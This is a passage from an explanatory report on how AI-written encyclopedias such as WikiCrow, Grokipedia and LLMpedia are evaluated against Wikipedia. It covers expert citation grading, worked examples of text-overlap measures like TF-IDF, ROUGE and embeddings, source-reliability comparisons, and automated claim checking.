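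Skarlinski and colleagues then sorted the 65 unsupported statements by type of error themselves, and they do not mention any blinding at this stage. They called a statement a "reasoning issue" if it contradicted its sources, went beyond them or had no support in them. Wikipedia had 26 of these and WikiCrow had 12, two of which may have come from confusing one gene with another. They called a statement an "attribution issue" if the information was probably in another source that the article cited, or if the citation was too broad, such as a link to a database's front page. Wikipedia had 16 of these and WikiCrow had 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. WikiCrow's one remaining error was a true but trivial statement.

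More than half of WikiCrow's 21.5-point lead over Wikipedia comes from missing and misplaced citations. If every uncited statement counts as correct, WikiCrow scores 86.5% and Wikipedia 75.1%, a gap of 11.4 points. If only reasoning issues count as errors, the scores are 93.0% and 84.6%, a gap of 8.4 points. Even this smaller gap does not measure a difference in truth, because a statement with a reasoning issue can be true.

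### Papers as the standard

Experts had compared encyclopedias before, most famously in *Nature*'s 2005 test of Wikipedia against Britannica, but studies of AI-written articles have usually treated Wikipedia as the correct reference. An AI article then loses points for correcting one of Wikipedia's mistakes. Such mistakes may not be rare, since about 15% of Wikipedia's statements in FutureHouse's sample had reasoning issues.

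Grading Wikipedia also gives WikiCrow's score a point of comparison. Wikipedia's failure rate was 38.5% under the same rules, more than twice WikiCrow's 17%, which would look bad for a reference work if reported alone.

Checking statements against their own citations also works when a reference doesn't mention the subject. The grader can determine whether the cited paper supports a statement without knowing everything about the gene, and anyone with access to the paper can repeat the check.

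But a paper can be wrong or out of date. In a separate experiment, Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to check 93 biology papers for contradictions with the rest of the literature, and they estimate that experts would confirm 1.64 per paper. A 1985 paper, for example, reported that the protein GBP occurs only in the cytosol, the fluid inside a cell, but later studies also found it in membranes and other parts of the cell. An article that repeated the 1985 finding and cited the paper would pass FutureHouse's test.

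The standard also suits WikiCrow, which writes each passage from a handful of sources and cites them immediately. On Wikipedia, one editor may add a sentence with a citation and another may reword it years later without opening the source. If the source no longer supports the sentence, graders rightly mark it as a fault because readers can't check it, but it may still be true. Like the supported share, the test doesn't measure omissions.

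### A narrow test, run by the developer

Wikipedia covers genes poorly. About 81% of the genes on FutureHouse's list had only a stub or no article, and the Gene Wiki group, which had worked on these pages, is inactive, according to Bayer (2024), in *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*. Leaving out the stubs made the Wikipedia sample better than a random selection of genes would have been, but the 61.5% is still weak evidence about articles that thousands of people read and correct.

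The choice of genes as the subject also helped WikiCrow. The same four headings work for nearly every gene, and most of what an article needs is in research papers. A biography or an article about a war would need other kinds of sources and more judgement about what to include. The test also covered only genes that already had a proper Wikipedia article, while FutureHouse had built the first WikiCrow to write about the 15,616 genes that lacked one. Those genes may have fewer papers about them, which would give the agent less to work with.

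FutureHouse built WikiCrow, wrote the grading rules and paid the graders. Blinding limits how much this could have biased the grades, and FutureHouse published both the articles and the grades so that others could check them. When Bayer went through the list on the WikiCrow website, he found 235 articles instead of 240, and some of the genes did not seem to have a Wikipedia article. He also considered the grading rules more lenient than Wikipedia's own, mainly because of the exception for common knowledge, though the same rules applied to the WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles.

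FutureHouse's *WikiCrow* page gives an error rate of about 9% for the first version, from December 2023. In the improved 2024 version, 13.5% of statements were unsupported. The system had not necessarily become worse, because the two tests had different rules. The earlier one used only single sentences with one source each and had no blinded outside graders.

Expert grading is expensive. Graders earned $10 per statement, or $20 if they finished more than 50 within about five days, so the 375 grades cost between $3,750 and $7,500. Grading one statement cost at least twice as much as writing a whole article. At the same rates, having experts check the 20,092 claims in the LLMpedia audit would cost $200,000 to $400,000, which explains why later studies use language models to check the citations instead.

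### WikiCrow since 2024

FutureHouse put the articles on a website where readers can look up a gene, and kept developing the agent behind them. *PaperQA2 achieves SOTA performance on RAG-QA Arena's science benchmark* (Rodriques and Skarlinski, 2025) presents PaperQA2 as a tool for literature research that can also search clinical trials. FutureHouse had told the model that its text "will go directly onto Wikipedia", but English Wikipedia has since banned unreviewed text written by language models (Bayer and Bri, 2026, *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*).

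No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models or other subjects. Expert grading was already rare. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a systematic review of automatic writing for Wikipedia, counts only three studies in which experts reviewed the output. For *WikiAutoGen* (2025), crowdworkers compared articles on 100 topics, but AI systems wrote all of them, and the questions were about readability, depth and overall preference. Makowska and Bayer (2026) review three academic comparisons of Grokipedia and Wikipedia in *Art museums on Wikidata; comparing three comparisons of Grokipedia and Wikipedia*. These comparisons measure features such as length, sources and similarity of wording, and none had experts grade the facts.

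Bayer and Bri describe the closest match on encyclopedia text, a study that Ashkinaze and colleagues published in May 2026. Crowdworkers compared AI rewrites of biased Wikipedia passages with rewrites by Wikipedia's editors, and rated the AI's version more neutral 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. In a passage about a herbal medicine clinic, the human editor changed the claim that it "can treat" certain conditions to "treats", which is stronger, while one AI version had "claims to treat". But the models also made changes unrelated to neutrality and sometimes added content. A reader comparing two versions for tone would not notice if the added content was false.

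Medical researchers have run blind comparisons that cover accuracy, though not of encyclopedia articles. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, a randomised trial from 2025, ChatGPT's summaries of medical evidence scored higher than the human ones on information, readability and level of detail. However, 11 of the 13 assessors were laypeople, who are unlikely to spot subtle medical errors.

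In *GPT-4 generates accurate and readable patient education materials* (2025), twenty urologists rated leaflets for cancer patients without knowing who had written them. For localised prostate cancer, the original leaflets averaged 4.3 for accuracy and GPT-4's averaged 3.7. For localised kidney cancer, both averaged 4.1. None of the differences in accuracy for localised cancers was statistically significant, but the urologists hardly agreed more than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.007 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). A similar calculation for FutureHouse's 40 repeated statements gives roughly 0.4. The two figures come from different scales and materials, but they suggest that experts agree more when they check a statement against a named source than when they rate a whole text for accuracy.

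## Grokipedia's text overlap with Wikipedia

The first large studies of Grokipedia measured how closely its text resembles Wikipedia's, because having experts grade it the way they graded WikiCrow would cost too much for all but a tiny sample. A program can compute this similarity for hundreds of thousands of articles, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of accuracy.

### Grokipedia's first year

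xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, about 12% as many as English Wikipedia had. Elon Musk, who had accused Wikipedia of spreading propaganda, promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth." Readers can suggest changes, which Grok reviews, but they cannot edit the text themselves. Many of the first articles ended with a note that their content came from Wikipedia under a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse if the new version credits the source and carries the same licence.

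DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in August 2026 that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing suggested edits that April, in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. On the ChatGPT article, Grokipedia approved 12 edits on 24 April and none after that. DiResta and Robertson found no decision from the previous three months across 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits. They also found signs of a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on 14 March. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) quotes their main findings. By the end of September, Grok was again checking articles and processing suggestions, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) describes the redesigned version 0.3 that followed.

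The two main similarity studies used copies of Grokipedia from October and November 2025, before the rewrite. In *Epistemic Substitution*, a citation study using pages from September 2026, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) believe that newer versions rely less on Wikipedia's wording. The overlap figures below describe Grokipedia at its launch and may be too high for the current site.

### TF-IDF cosine, step by step

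TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) cosine compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. A score of 0 means the texts have no weighted words in common, and 1 means they use the same words in the same proportions.

Suppose Wikipedia's article on the engineer Vannevar Bush contains the sentence "Bush was born in Everett in 1890." One AI article has "Bush was born in Everett in 1980", which is false. Another has "The birthplace of Bush, 1890, is Everett", which is clumsy but true. The first step is to count the words:

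| Word | Wikipedia | False sentence | True sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everett | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| was | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| born | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| in | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1890 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1980 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the, birthplace, of, is | 0 | 0 | 1 each |

Each column is a list of numbers, or vector. The cosine of two vectors a and b is:

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

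The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squares add up to 9 for both Wikipedia's sentence and the false sentence, so each has length 3. Multiplying their matching counts gives 1 each for "Bush", "Everett", "was" and "born", and 4 for "in", for a total of 8. Their cosine is 8 ÷ (3 × 3) = 0.89. The true sentence has length √7 and shares only "Bush", "Everett" and "1890" with Wikipedia's, so its cosine is 3 ÷ (3 × √7) = 0.38.

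The false sentence scores higher largely because of "was" and "in", which give no information about Bush. Researchers often delete such "stop words" before counting. Doing so here leaves four words in each sentence, three of which match Wikipedia's, so the false and true sentences both score 0.75.

TF-IDF also multiplies each count by a weight that depends on how many texts in some larger collection contain the word. A simple version is:

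weight = log₁₀(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word)

Take a toy collection of 1,000 articles:

| Word | Articles containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| was, in, the, of, is | 1,000 each | 0 |
| born | 100 | 1 |
| Bush, birthplace, 1890, 1980 | 10 each | 2 |
| Everett | 1 | 3 |

Wikipedia's sentence now has the entries 2 for "Bush", 1 for "born", 3 for "Everett" and 2 for "1890", and its length is √18. The false sentence has the same length and matches it on everything except the year, so its cosine is (4 + 1 + 9) ÷ 18 = 0.78. The true sentence has length √21 and a cosine of (4 + 9 + 4) ÷ (√18 × √21) = 0.87, so the weights have put it ahead of the false one.

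This order depends on what the other articles in the collection contain. If each of the two years appears in 100 articles instead of 10, the weight of a year falls from 2 to 1, and the false sentence scores 0.93 while the true one scores 0.85.

Errors in word order don't change the score, whatever weights are used. For example, "Everett was born in Bush in 1890" scores 1 because it has exactly the same words as Wikipedia's sentence.

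### Phrases and embeddings

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "Bush was born" is a 3-gram. Comparing n-grams takes word order into account. The overlap coefficient divides the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share by the number of distinct n-grams in whichever text has fewer. The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined.

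| Measure | False sentence | True sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, single words | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Overlap coefficient, single words | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Overlap coefficient, 2-grams | 0.83 | 0 |
| Overlap coefficient, 3-grams | 0.80 | 0 |

A paraphrase is less likely to match its source when the phrases being compared are longer. This makes 3-grams good for detecting copying, because two people writing independently about Bush will both use his name but are unlikely to share most of their three-word phrases.

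Embedding similarity is less affected by paraphrase. A neural network, trained on many examples to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings, turns each passage into a vector of several hundred numbers. The score is again the cosine between the two vectors. "Birthplace" and "was born in" count as related even though they share no words. But "1890" and "1980" also count as related, since both are years in a sentence about someone's birth, so the embedding of the false sentence can be very close to that of the true one. BERTScore, a related measure, computes an embedding for each word in its context, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities.

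Length affects these measures differently. If an AI article copies a Wikipedia article in full and then adds an equal amount of text that shares no words with it, the overlap coefficient for single words is still 1, because the AI article contains every word of the shorter text. The Jaccard index falls to 0.5 if both halves have the same number of distinct words, and the cosine falls to 0.71 if their vectors are equally long. In real articles these two scores would fall less, because added text on the same subject would share some words with the original.

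Length can also raise an overlap score without any copying. A 9,000-word article uses more of its subject's ordinary vocabulary than a 900-word one, so it will contain more of the words in any shorter article on the same subject. This matters for Grokipedia because its articles are often longer than Wikipedia's.

### A third of the most-edited articles are close copies

*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compares 17,790 pairs of articles downloaded in early November 2025. Yasseri and Mohammadi started with the 20,000 most-edited articles on English Wikipedia, removed lists and pages about dates, and kept pairs in which both versions had at least 500 words of prose. Before comparing the texts, they removed Wikipedia's tables and infoboxes (the boxes of key facts beside many articles).

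| Measure | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF cosine | 0.684 | 0.186 |
| Jaccard index, single words | 0.434 | 0.299 |
| Overlap coefficient, single words | 0.640 | 0.235 |
| Overlap coefficient, 2-grams | 0.411 | 0.373 |
| Overlap coefficient, 3-grams | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.862 | 0.102 |
| BERTScore | 0.306 | 0.369 |

The similarity scores between Grokipedia and Wikipedia in this table include both 86% and 37%. The TF-IDF cosine counts single words and two-word phrases after removing stop words. Yasseri and Mohammadi do not say which collection of texts they used to calculate how much weight rare words get, so another team could get a different average from the same articles.

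The averages are also misleading because few articles are near them. On most measures, the scores have two peaks, one for articles that closely follow Wikipedia and one for articles that differ a lot. For example, if a third of the articles shared about 90% of their 3-grams with Wikipedia and the rest shared about 10%, the average would be around 37%, although no article would be close to that figure.

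*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), the published version, gives more prominence to two groups of article pairs than to the averages. It combines eight similarity measures into one score and classes 6,089 pairs (34%) as highly similar and 11,701 (66%) as highly different. The highly similar articles average 5,125 words in Grokipedia and 5,062 in Wikipedia, while the highly different ones average 8,983 words in Grokipedia and 6,915 in Wikipedia.

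The study changed considerably between versions. An early version covered 1,800 of the most-edited articles and described Grokipedia as highly derivative of Wikipedia. The expanded preprint added the two groups, but its discussion still describes Grokipedia's articles as "several times longer" on average, although they are 22% longer by its own figures. The published version calls them only "generally longer". Its main text omits the average TF-IDF cosine, so the 0.684 average comes from the preprint, although both versions use the same number of pairs.

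Wikipedia has 34 references per 1,000 words in the highly similar pairs and Grokipedia has 21. The gap is almost the same in the highly different pairs, at 35 and 21. Mohammadi and Yasseri attribute the differences between the encyclopedias mainly to the highly different pairs, which is true of length and readability but not of references. Unless the two sites' page layouts distorted the count, Grokipedia dropped references even where it kept the text.

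### What "90% similar" means

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia. Between 28 and 30 October 2025, they downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the site. They found a note crediting Wikipedia in 496,058 of them (56%).

They then cut every article into passages of 250 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100, and computed an embedding for each. They compared every Wikipedia passage with every passage in the matching Grokipedia article, kept the closest matches and averaged them. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the licence note and 0.77 for the rest.

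Triedman and Mantzarlis write these averages as "90%" and "77%", but they are cosines between embeddings, not proportions of copied text. Two independently written passages about the same power station would also have a fairly high cosine, and the study's main results include no such pairs for comparison. Without that baseline, 0.77 is hard to interpret, because it could mean extensive paraphrasing or just a shared subject. The difference between 0.90 and 0.77 is more informative, since both figures come from the same procedure.

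The gap between the two groups might be wider if article length had no effect. Articles without the note are usually longer, and keeping only the closest match favours long articles because they offer more passages to choose from.

The licence note is also an imperfect sign of copying. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no note, but its opening was identical to Wikipedia's, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Articles with the note came with a log of the changes Grok had made to Wikipedia's text. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats every article with the note as an unchanged copy and every other article as rewritten, which probably puts a fair number of articles in the wrong group.

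With that caution, their results help explain why 56% of all articles had the note but only 34% of Yasseri and Mohammadi's pairs were highly similar. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite a Wikipedia article if it had many references, many recent edits or many reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change. The 20,000 most-edited articles presumably include many of these. Triedman and Mantzarlis similarly found, in a random sample of 30,000 articles, that those Wikipedia rates highest were far more likely to lack the note. Short and unfinished articles were more often adapted directly.

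### Why the two studies' figures cannot be compared

The 0.684 score measures shared words and phrases, while the 0.90 and 0.77 scores measure closeness of meaning as a neural network represents it. A good paraphrase lowers the first kind of score much more than the second, so the lower number doesn't show that one study found less similarity than the other.

Yasseri and Mohammadi's embedding average of 0.862 seems more comparable to Triedman and Mantzarlis's scores, but the two studies differ in three ways. Yasseri and Mohammadi used the network all-MiniLM-L6-v2 instead of Google's EmbeddingGemma, and different networks spread their scores over different ranges. They also covered heavily edited articles instead of nearly the whole site, and compared whole articles instead of passages.

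The third problem, possibly the largest, is that the score of 0.862 may be based only on the articles' opening paragraphs. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts off its input after 256 tokens, and Yasseri and Mohammadi do not mention splitting the articles, which run to thousands of words. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that similarity is highest in the introduction and falls steadily after it, so a score from the openings alone would overstate the articles' similarity. The BERTScore average covers only the first 50 sentences of each article and probably has the same bias.

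The two studies also group articles differently. Mohammadi and Yasseri divided their pairs by measured similarity, which shows how many articles are alike but makes the first group more similar by definition. Triedman and Mantzarlis divided theirs by the licence note and then measured similarity, to test whether the note predicts it. Articles with the note were more similar on average.

A fair comparison would require applying both teams' methods to the same articles. The existing figures support only the conclusion that a large part of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia at launch, and that Grok had substantially rewritten many of the most prominent articles.

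### Less reliable sources

Articles with similar wording can cite different sources. Wikipedia's editors maintain a list of 880 frequently discussed websites, with ratings such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "blacklisted". Triedman and Mantzarlis checked the citations in Grokipedia and Wikipedia against this list.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
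| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for subjects whose Grokipedia article has no licence note | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Grokipedia looks worse in the last two rows than in the third because it cites almost twice as many sources in total, so each article has more chances to include a bad one.

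The list also favors Wikipedia, since its editors try to avoid sources they have rated poorly. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with reliability scores from 0 to 1, which other researchers had combined from several expert ratings of news sites. Sites scoring at least 0.6 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sites scoring 0.2 or less received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. The comparison favors Wikipedia under both sets of ratings, but both leave out most of the sources that the encyclopedias cite.

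Grokipedia's articles differed most from Wikipedia's on disputed subjects, where they also cited weak sources more often. Of the 2,056 Grokipedia articles on topics that Wikipedia classes as controversial, 85.5% cited a generally unreliable source and 21.7% cited a blacklisted one. About 93% of these articles had no licence note, compared with 44% of the whole site.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found about twice as many references in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, while Yasseri and Mohammadi found fewer per 1,000 words. The results differ partly because the first study counts total references and the second divides by length. But multiplying Yasseri and Mohammadi's average length by their average density gives roughly 160 references per article for Grokipedia and 220 for Wikipedia, so the choice of articles must matter too. Wikipedia's most-edited articles have hundreds of references, while its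 ordinary articles have few.

Findings about types of sources also depend on how researchers count. Among the 100 websites that each encyclopedia cites most, Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic ones for Grokipedia and two for Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles and found that Grokipedia relied less than Wikipedia on academic sources and journalism, and more on user-generated content and publications by advocacy groups and think tanks. This later study covers far fewer articles, but it classifies the cited work instead of the website that hosts it, which is a better way to identify academic sources. It also uses a much newer copy of Grokipedia, so the sourcing may have changed between the studies.

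None of these ratings shows whether a claim is true. Grokipedia's article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt mentioned the fallout from the 1999 dioxin scandal, in which contaminated animal feed got into Belgium's food supply. As its source, the article cited a conversation in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. The scandal did happen, but the conversation isn't independent evidence of it, because Grok also writes the encyclopedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to Grok conversations of this kind. A grader checking only accuracy would mark the claim correct, but one checking citations, as in FutureHouse's test, would have good reason to fail it.

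### Overlap as an older measure of quality

Before Grokipedia, researchers already scored machine-written text by its overlap with human writing. The most common measure is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for testing summaries. ROUGE-1 is the share of the words in a human reference text that also appear in the machine's text, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for two-word phrases. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Many studies combine these shares with the corresponding shares of the machine's text, so that a system cannot get a high score just by writing more.

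With Wikipedia's sentence about Bush as the reference, the false sentence has a ROUGE-1 score of 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86, and the true sentence has a score of 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. The ROUGE-L scores are 0.86 for the false sentence and 0.29 for the true one.

*Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Peter Liu, Mohammad Saleh and colleagues, 2018) used ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap, to evaluate models trained to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its cited sources and web search results. This task is now known as WikiSum. The best model scored 38.8 out of 100. Overlap was a sensible way to compare the models because they all had to reproduce the same text. But the paper also presents the ROUGE scores, together with other results, as evidence that the model could extract relevant facts. A model that picked the right subject but got the dates wrong would still do well on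 those results.

The same paper, which treats high overlap in the model's output as a sign of success, makes better use of overlap as a sign of copying in the sources. Many web pages are copies of Wikipedia, and a model given one as a source could simply reproduce it. Liu, Saleh and colleagues therefore discarded any source that contained more than half of the distinct words in some section of the Wikipedia article.

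STORM, a Stanford system that searches the web, plans an outline and writes a full article, came six years later. In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Yijia Shao, Yucheng Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested it on 100 recent, good-quality Wikipedia articles. STORM had a ROUGE-1 of 45.8, compared with 44.3 for the strongest alternative and 25.6 for a model that wrote without searching. Shao and colleagues also counted how many of the people, places and organisations in the Wikipedia article appeared in STORM's version, checked whether the cited pages supported its sentences, and asked experienced Wikipedia editors for their opinion. The editors noticed that STORM carried over bias from its sources and drew connections between unrelated facts. ROUGE cannot detect either fault, because an article can have both and still use the same words as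 the Wikipedia article.

### Evidence of copying, not of truth

Long shared phrases are strong evidence of copying, and shared mistakes are even stronger evidence. Two writers could independently describe the Mejia power station in similar terms, but they are unlikely to both write "Commissioned on 1996". High embedding similarity is weaker evidence of copying, though it is a good sign that two articles cover the same subject. A very low score could mean that a program has paired the article on a person with one on a village of the same name.

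If Grok copied a Wikipedia article without changing it, the copy was as accurate as Wikipedia's version at the time and had the same mistakes. It becomes less accurate than Wikipedia's version if editors later correct those mistakes. Text overlap is therefore evidence of accuracy only when combined with what we know about Wikipedia's accuracy, and only if the differences between the texts don't affect accuracy.

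An article can share most of its text with the original and still contain many false claims. If someone copied a 5,000-word Wikipedia article with 500 claims and changed 100 dates, each in a different claim, a fifth of the claims would now be false. The copy would still share about 94% of its 3-grams with the original, because each changed word affects only three of them. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge a similar weakness in their embeddings, which can fail to reflect a single word that changes how a reader understands an event.

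Low overlap is also poor evidence of error. Wikipedia's article on the Canadian actress Ellen David listed her films in one very long sentence. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred Grokipedia's version, which had a readable summary and a table of her roles. This rewriting helped the reader but lowered the similarity score. Correcting a false date from Wikipedia would also lower the score slightly, even though it would make the article more accurate.

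Copying also distorts accuracy checks against Wikipedia, because copied articles pass almost automatically. Suppose 56% of an encyclopedia's articles are exact copies with a supported share of 100%, and the AI wrote the rest, with a supported share of 70%. The average is 87%, which overstates the accuracy of the AI's own writing. An audit of Grokipedia should therefore report copied and rewritten articles separately, or measure accuracy and overlap on the same articles, as Saeed and Razniewski did for LLMpedia and Grokipedia.

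## LLMpedia's articles checked against Wikipedia and the web

Copying can inflate Grokipedia's accuracy scores. This is less of a problem for LLMpedia because its models wrote from memory, though they may have memorised some of Wikipedia's wording in training. Saeed and Razniewski checked a sample of the articles and found that Wikipedia contradicts very few of the claims but neither confirms nor contradicts almost a third of them. They conclude that the model's knowledge is mostly sound but that there is too little evidence to confirm it. However, the figures would look much the same if the model had invented many of the details.

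### From one article to a million

The encyclopedia starts with an article on Vannevar Bush. The model proposes six or seven section headings, writes the article under them and adds links to people, places, organisations and works. It then writes articles on those subjects, which contain further links, and so on. An article's distance from the Bush article is the number of links, or "hops", between them.

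OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote 70.2 million links, most of them to subjects it had already linked elsewhere. A program merged different spellings of the same name, and the model rejected generic terms such as "engineer" and identified duplicates such as "Deutschland" and "Germany". About 1.06 million subjects remained, and gpt-5-mini wrote articles on 1,008,947 of them. Of the subjects, 58 are one link from Bush, 2,344 are two links away, and about 96% are at least four links away. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can download, wrote about 120,000 articles each, starting from the same subject. Most of LLMpedia's other articles are on set topics such as ancient Babylon.

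The instructions may encourage the model to invent facts. They call for about 716 words, Wikipedia's average article length, and 15 to 30 links on every subject, however little known, and give the model no option to decline. The same research group used a more cautious prompt for GPTKB, a database of facts from the memory of OpenAI's models. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) shows that this prompt lets the model list as few as five facts about an obscure subject, or none if it has no information about the subject.

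### Two sources of evidence

A smaller model, gpt-4.1-nano, extracts up to ten claims from each sampled article and later judges them. The articles are several hundred words long, so most probably contain more than ten claims. Min and colleagues found that early claims are supported more often than late ones, so the scores will be too high if the model tends to pick claims from the opening.

The program first checks the claims against the full Wikipedia article on the subject. In a separate check, it searches the web for the subject's name, with Wikipedia and Wikidata blocked. It gives each website a quality score from 0 to 100, discards those below 60 and uses up to three pages from the rest. Saeed and Razniewski set the scores of 133 websites, including Britannica (100), NASA (95) and Reuters (94). Any other site ending in .edu, .gov or .org automatically gets 70, so some evidence can come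 from sites nobody has vetted.

A claim should not count as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it, so the program changes "refuted" to "unverifiable" if the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". This affected 2.3% of the claims initially judged refuted. In a small test, a human annotator agreed with 88% of the judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence.

### A random sample of 1,000 articles

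The main results come from 1,000 randomly chosen articles by gpt-5-mini. Saeed and Razniewski repeat the figures for the first and last rows below in their September 2026 paper on the LLMpedia website.

| Subjects | Evidence | Sampled | With usable evidence | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Wikipedia | 1,000 | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| All | Web | 1,000 | 779 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
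| Not in Wikipedia | Web | 433 | 311 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

Across the whole sample, about 57% of the claims are supported, 1% are refuted and 42% are unverifiable. These figures combine the Wikipedia results for the 567 subjects it covers with the web results for the 311 others that had usable pages. All claims about the remaining 122 subjects count as unverifiable because there was no evidence to check them against.

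The choice of evidence has a large effect on the supported share. Of the 779 subjects with usable web pages, 468 also have a Wikipedia article. Calculated from the table, the average supported share for those 468 is about 56% on web evidence, 12 points below the Wikipedia result for mostly the same articles. At least some of the unverifiable claims must therefore be true, but the program failed to confirm them.

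The web results also give some support to Saeed and Razniewski's reading, because the supported share is nearly the same for subjects with a Wikipedia article (56%) and those without one (58%). But the comparison leaves out subjects with no usable web page, which make up 17% of those with a Wikipedia article and 28% of those without. The model may be less accurate on these subjects.

### Results by distance from the start

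Articles further from Bush have fewer supported claims. The table covers only subjects with a Wikipedia article.

| Hops from Bush | Articles checked | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Precision among decided claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 97.7% |
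| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% |

The 94% at the top is based on only ten articles. Of ten claims in Bush's own article, which the table leaves out, seven were supported and three were unverifiable.

Saeed and Razniewski link the decline to Wikipedia's subject coverage, which falls from 100% at one hop to 51% at six. But the table already excludes subjects without a Wikipedia article, so missing articles can't explain the decline directly. Wikipedia's articles may be shorter at greater distances, which would leave more of the model's claims unconfirmed. This is plausible because Giordano and Razniewski found a median length of 311 words in a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, while gpt-5-mini's first 120,000 articles average 885. At those lengths, even a flawless model article would contain many facts that the Wikipedia article leaves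 out.

The low false-claim rate is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because Wikipedia can refute only claims it has information on. Suppose 5% of claims are false at every distance from the start, and Wikipedia has information on 80% of all claims near the start but only 50% far away. If false claims are as likely to be covered as true ones, the measured false-claim rate would fall from 4% to 2.5%. A measured rate that stays level while coverage shrinks could mean that the model is making more errors.

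Precision among decided claims, which corrects for some of this, weakly suggests such a rise. Of the decided claims, 1.3% were refuted at two and three hops and 3.5% at six. But only about ten claims were refuted at three hops and ten at six, so the difference could be due to chance.

The line between refuted and unverifiable claims also seems to depend on the test. Before the main run, Saeed and Razniewski tried different settings on encyclopedias of 5,000 articles each, which would reach about three hops from Bush. With the settings they later chose for the main run, 4.5% of claims were refuted and 6.0% were unverifiable. At two and three hops in the main audit, about 1% were refuted and 14% to 19% were unverifiable. They do not explain the difference.

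In the same trial, having the model first list facts of which it was at least 75% confident reduced the unverifiable rate from 6.0% to 3.4% and the false-claim rate from 4.5% to 3.6%. This suggests that some unverifiable claims were guesses, although high-confidence facts are also more likely to be in Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski left this step out of the main run because it would have cost about $850 more per million articles.

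### Three models compared

Only 7.3% of all the subjects the three models chose appear in all three encyclopedias. Saeed and Razniewski checked 1,000 of these shared subjects and 1,000 from each model's own selection. For gpt-5-mini they used only the first 120,000 subjects, which are closer to Bush, so its scores are higher than in the random sample.

| | gpt-5-mini | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
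| Supported, shared subjects | 88.6% | 85.8% | 79.1% |
| Supported, own subjects | 78.6% | 77.6% | 64.5% |
| Precision among decided claims, shared subjects | 98.5% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| Precision among decided claims, own subjects | 97.8% | 95.5% | 94.1% |

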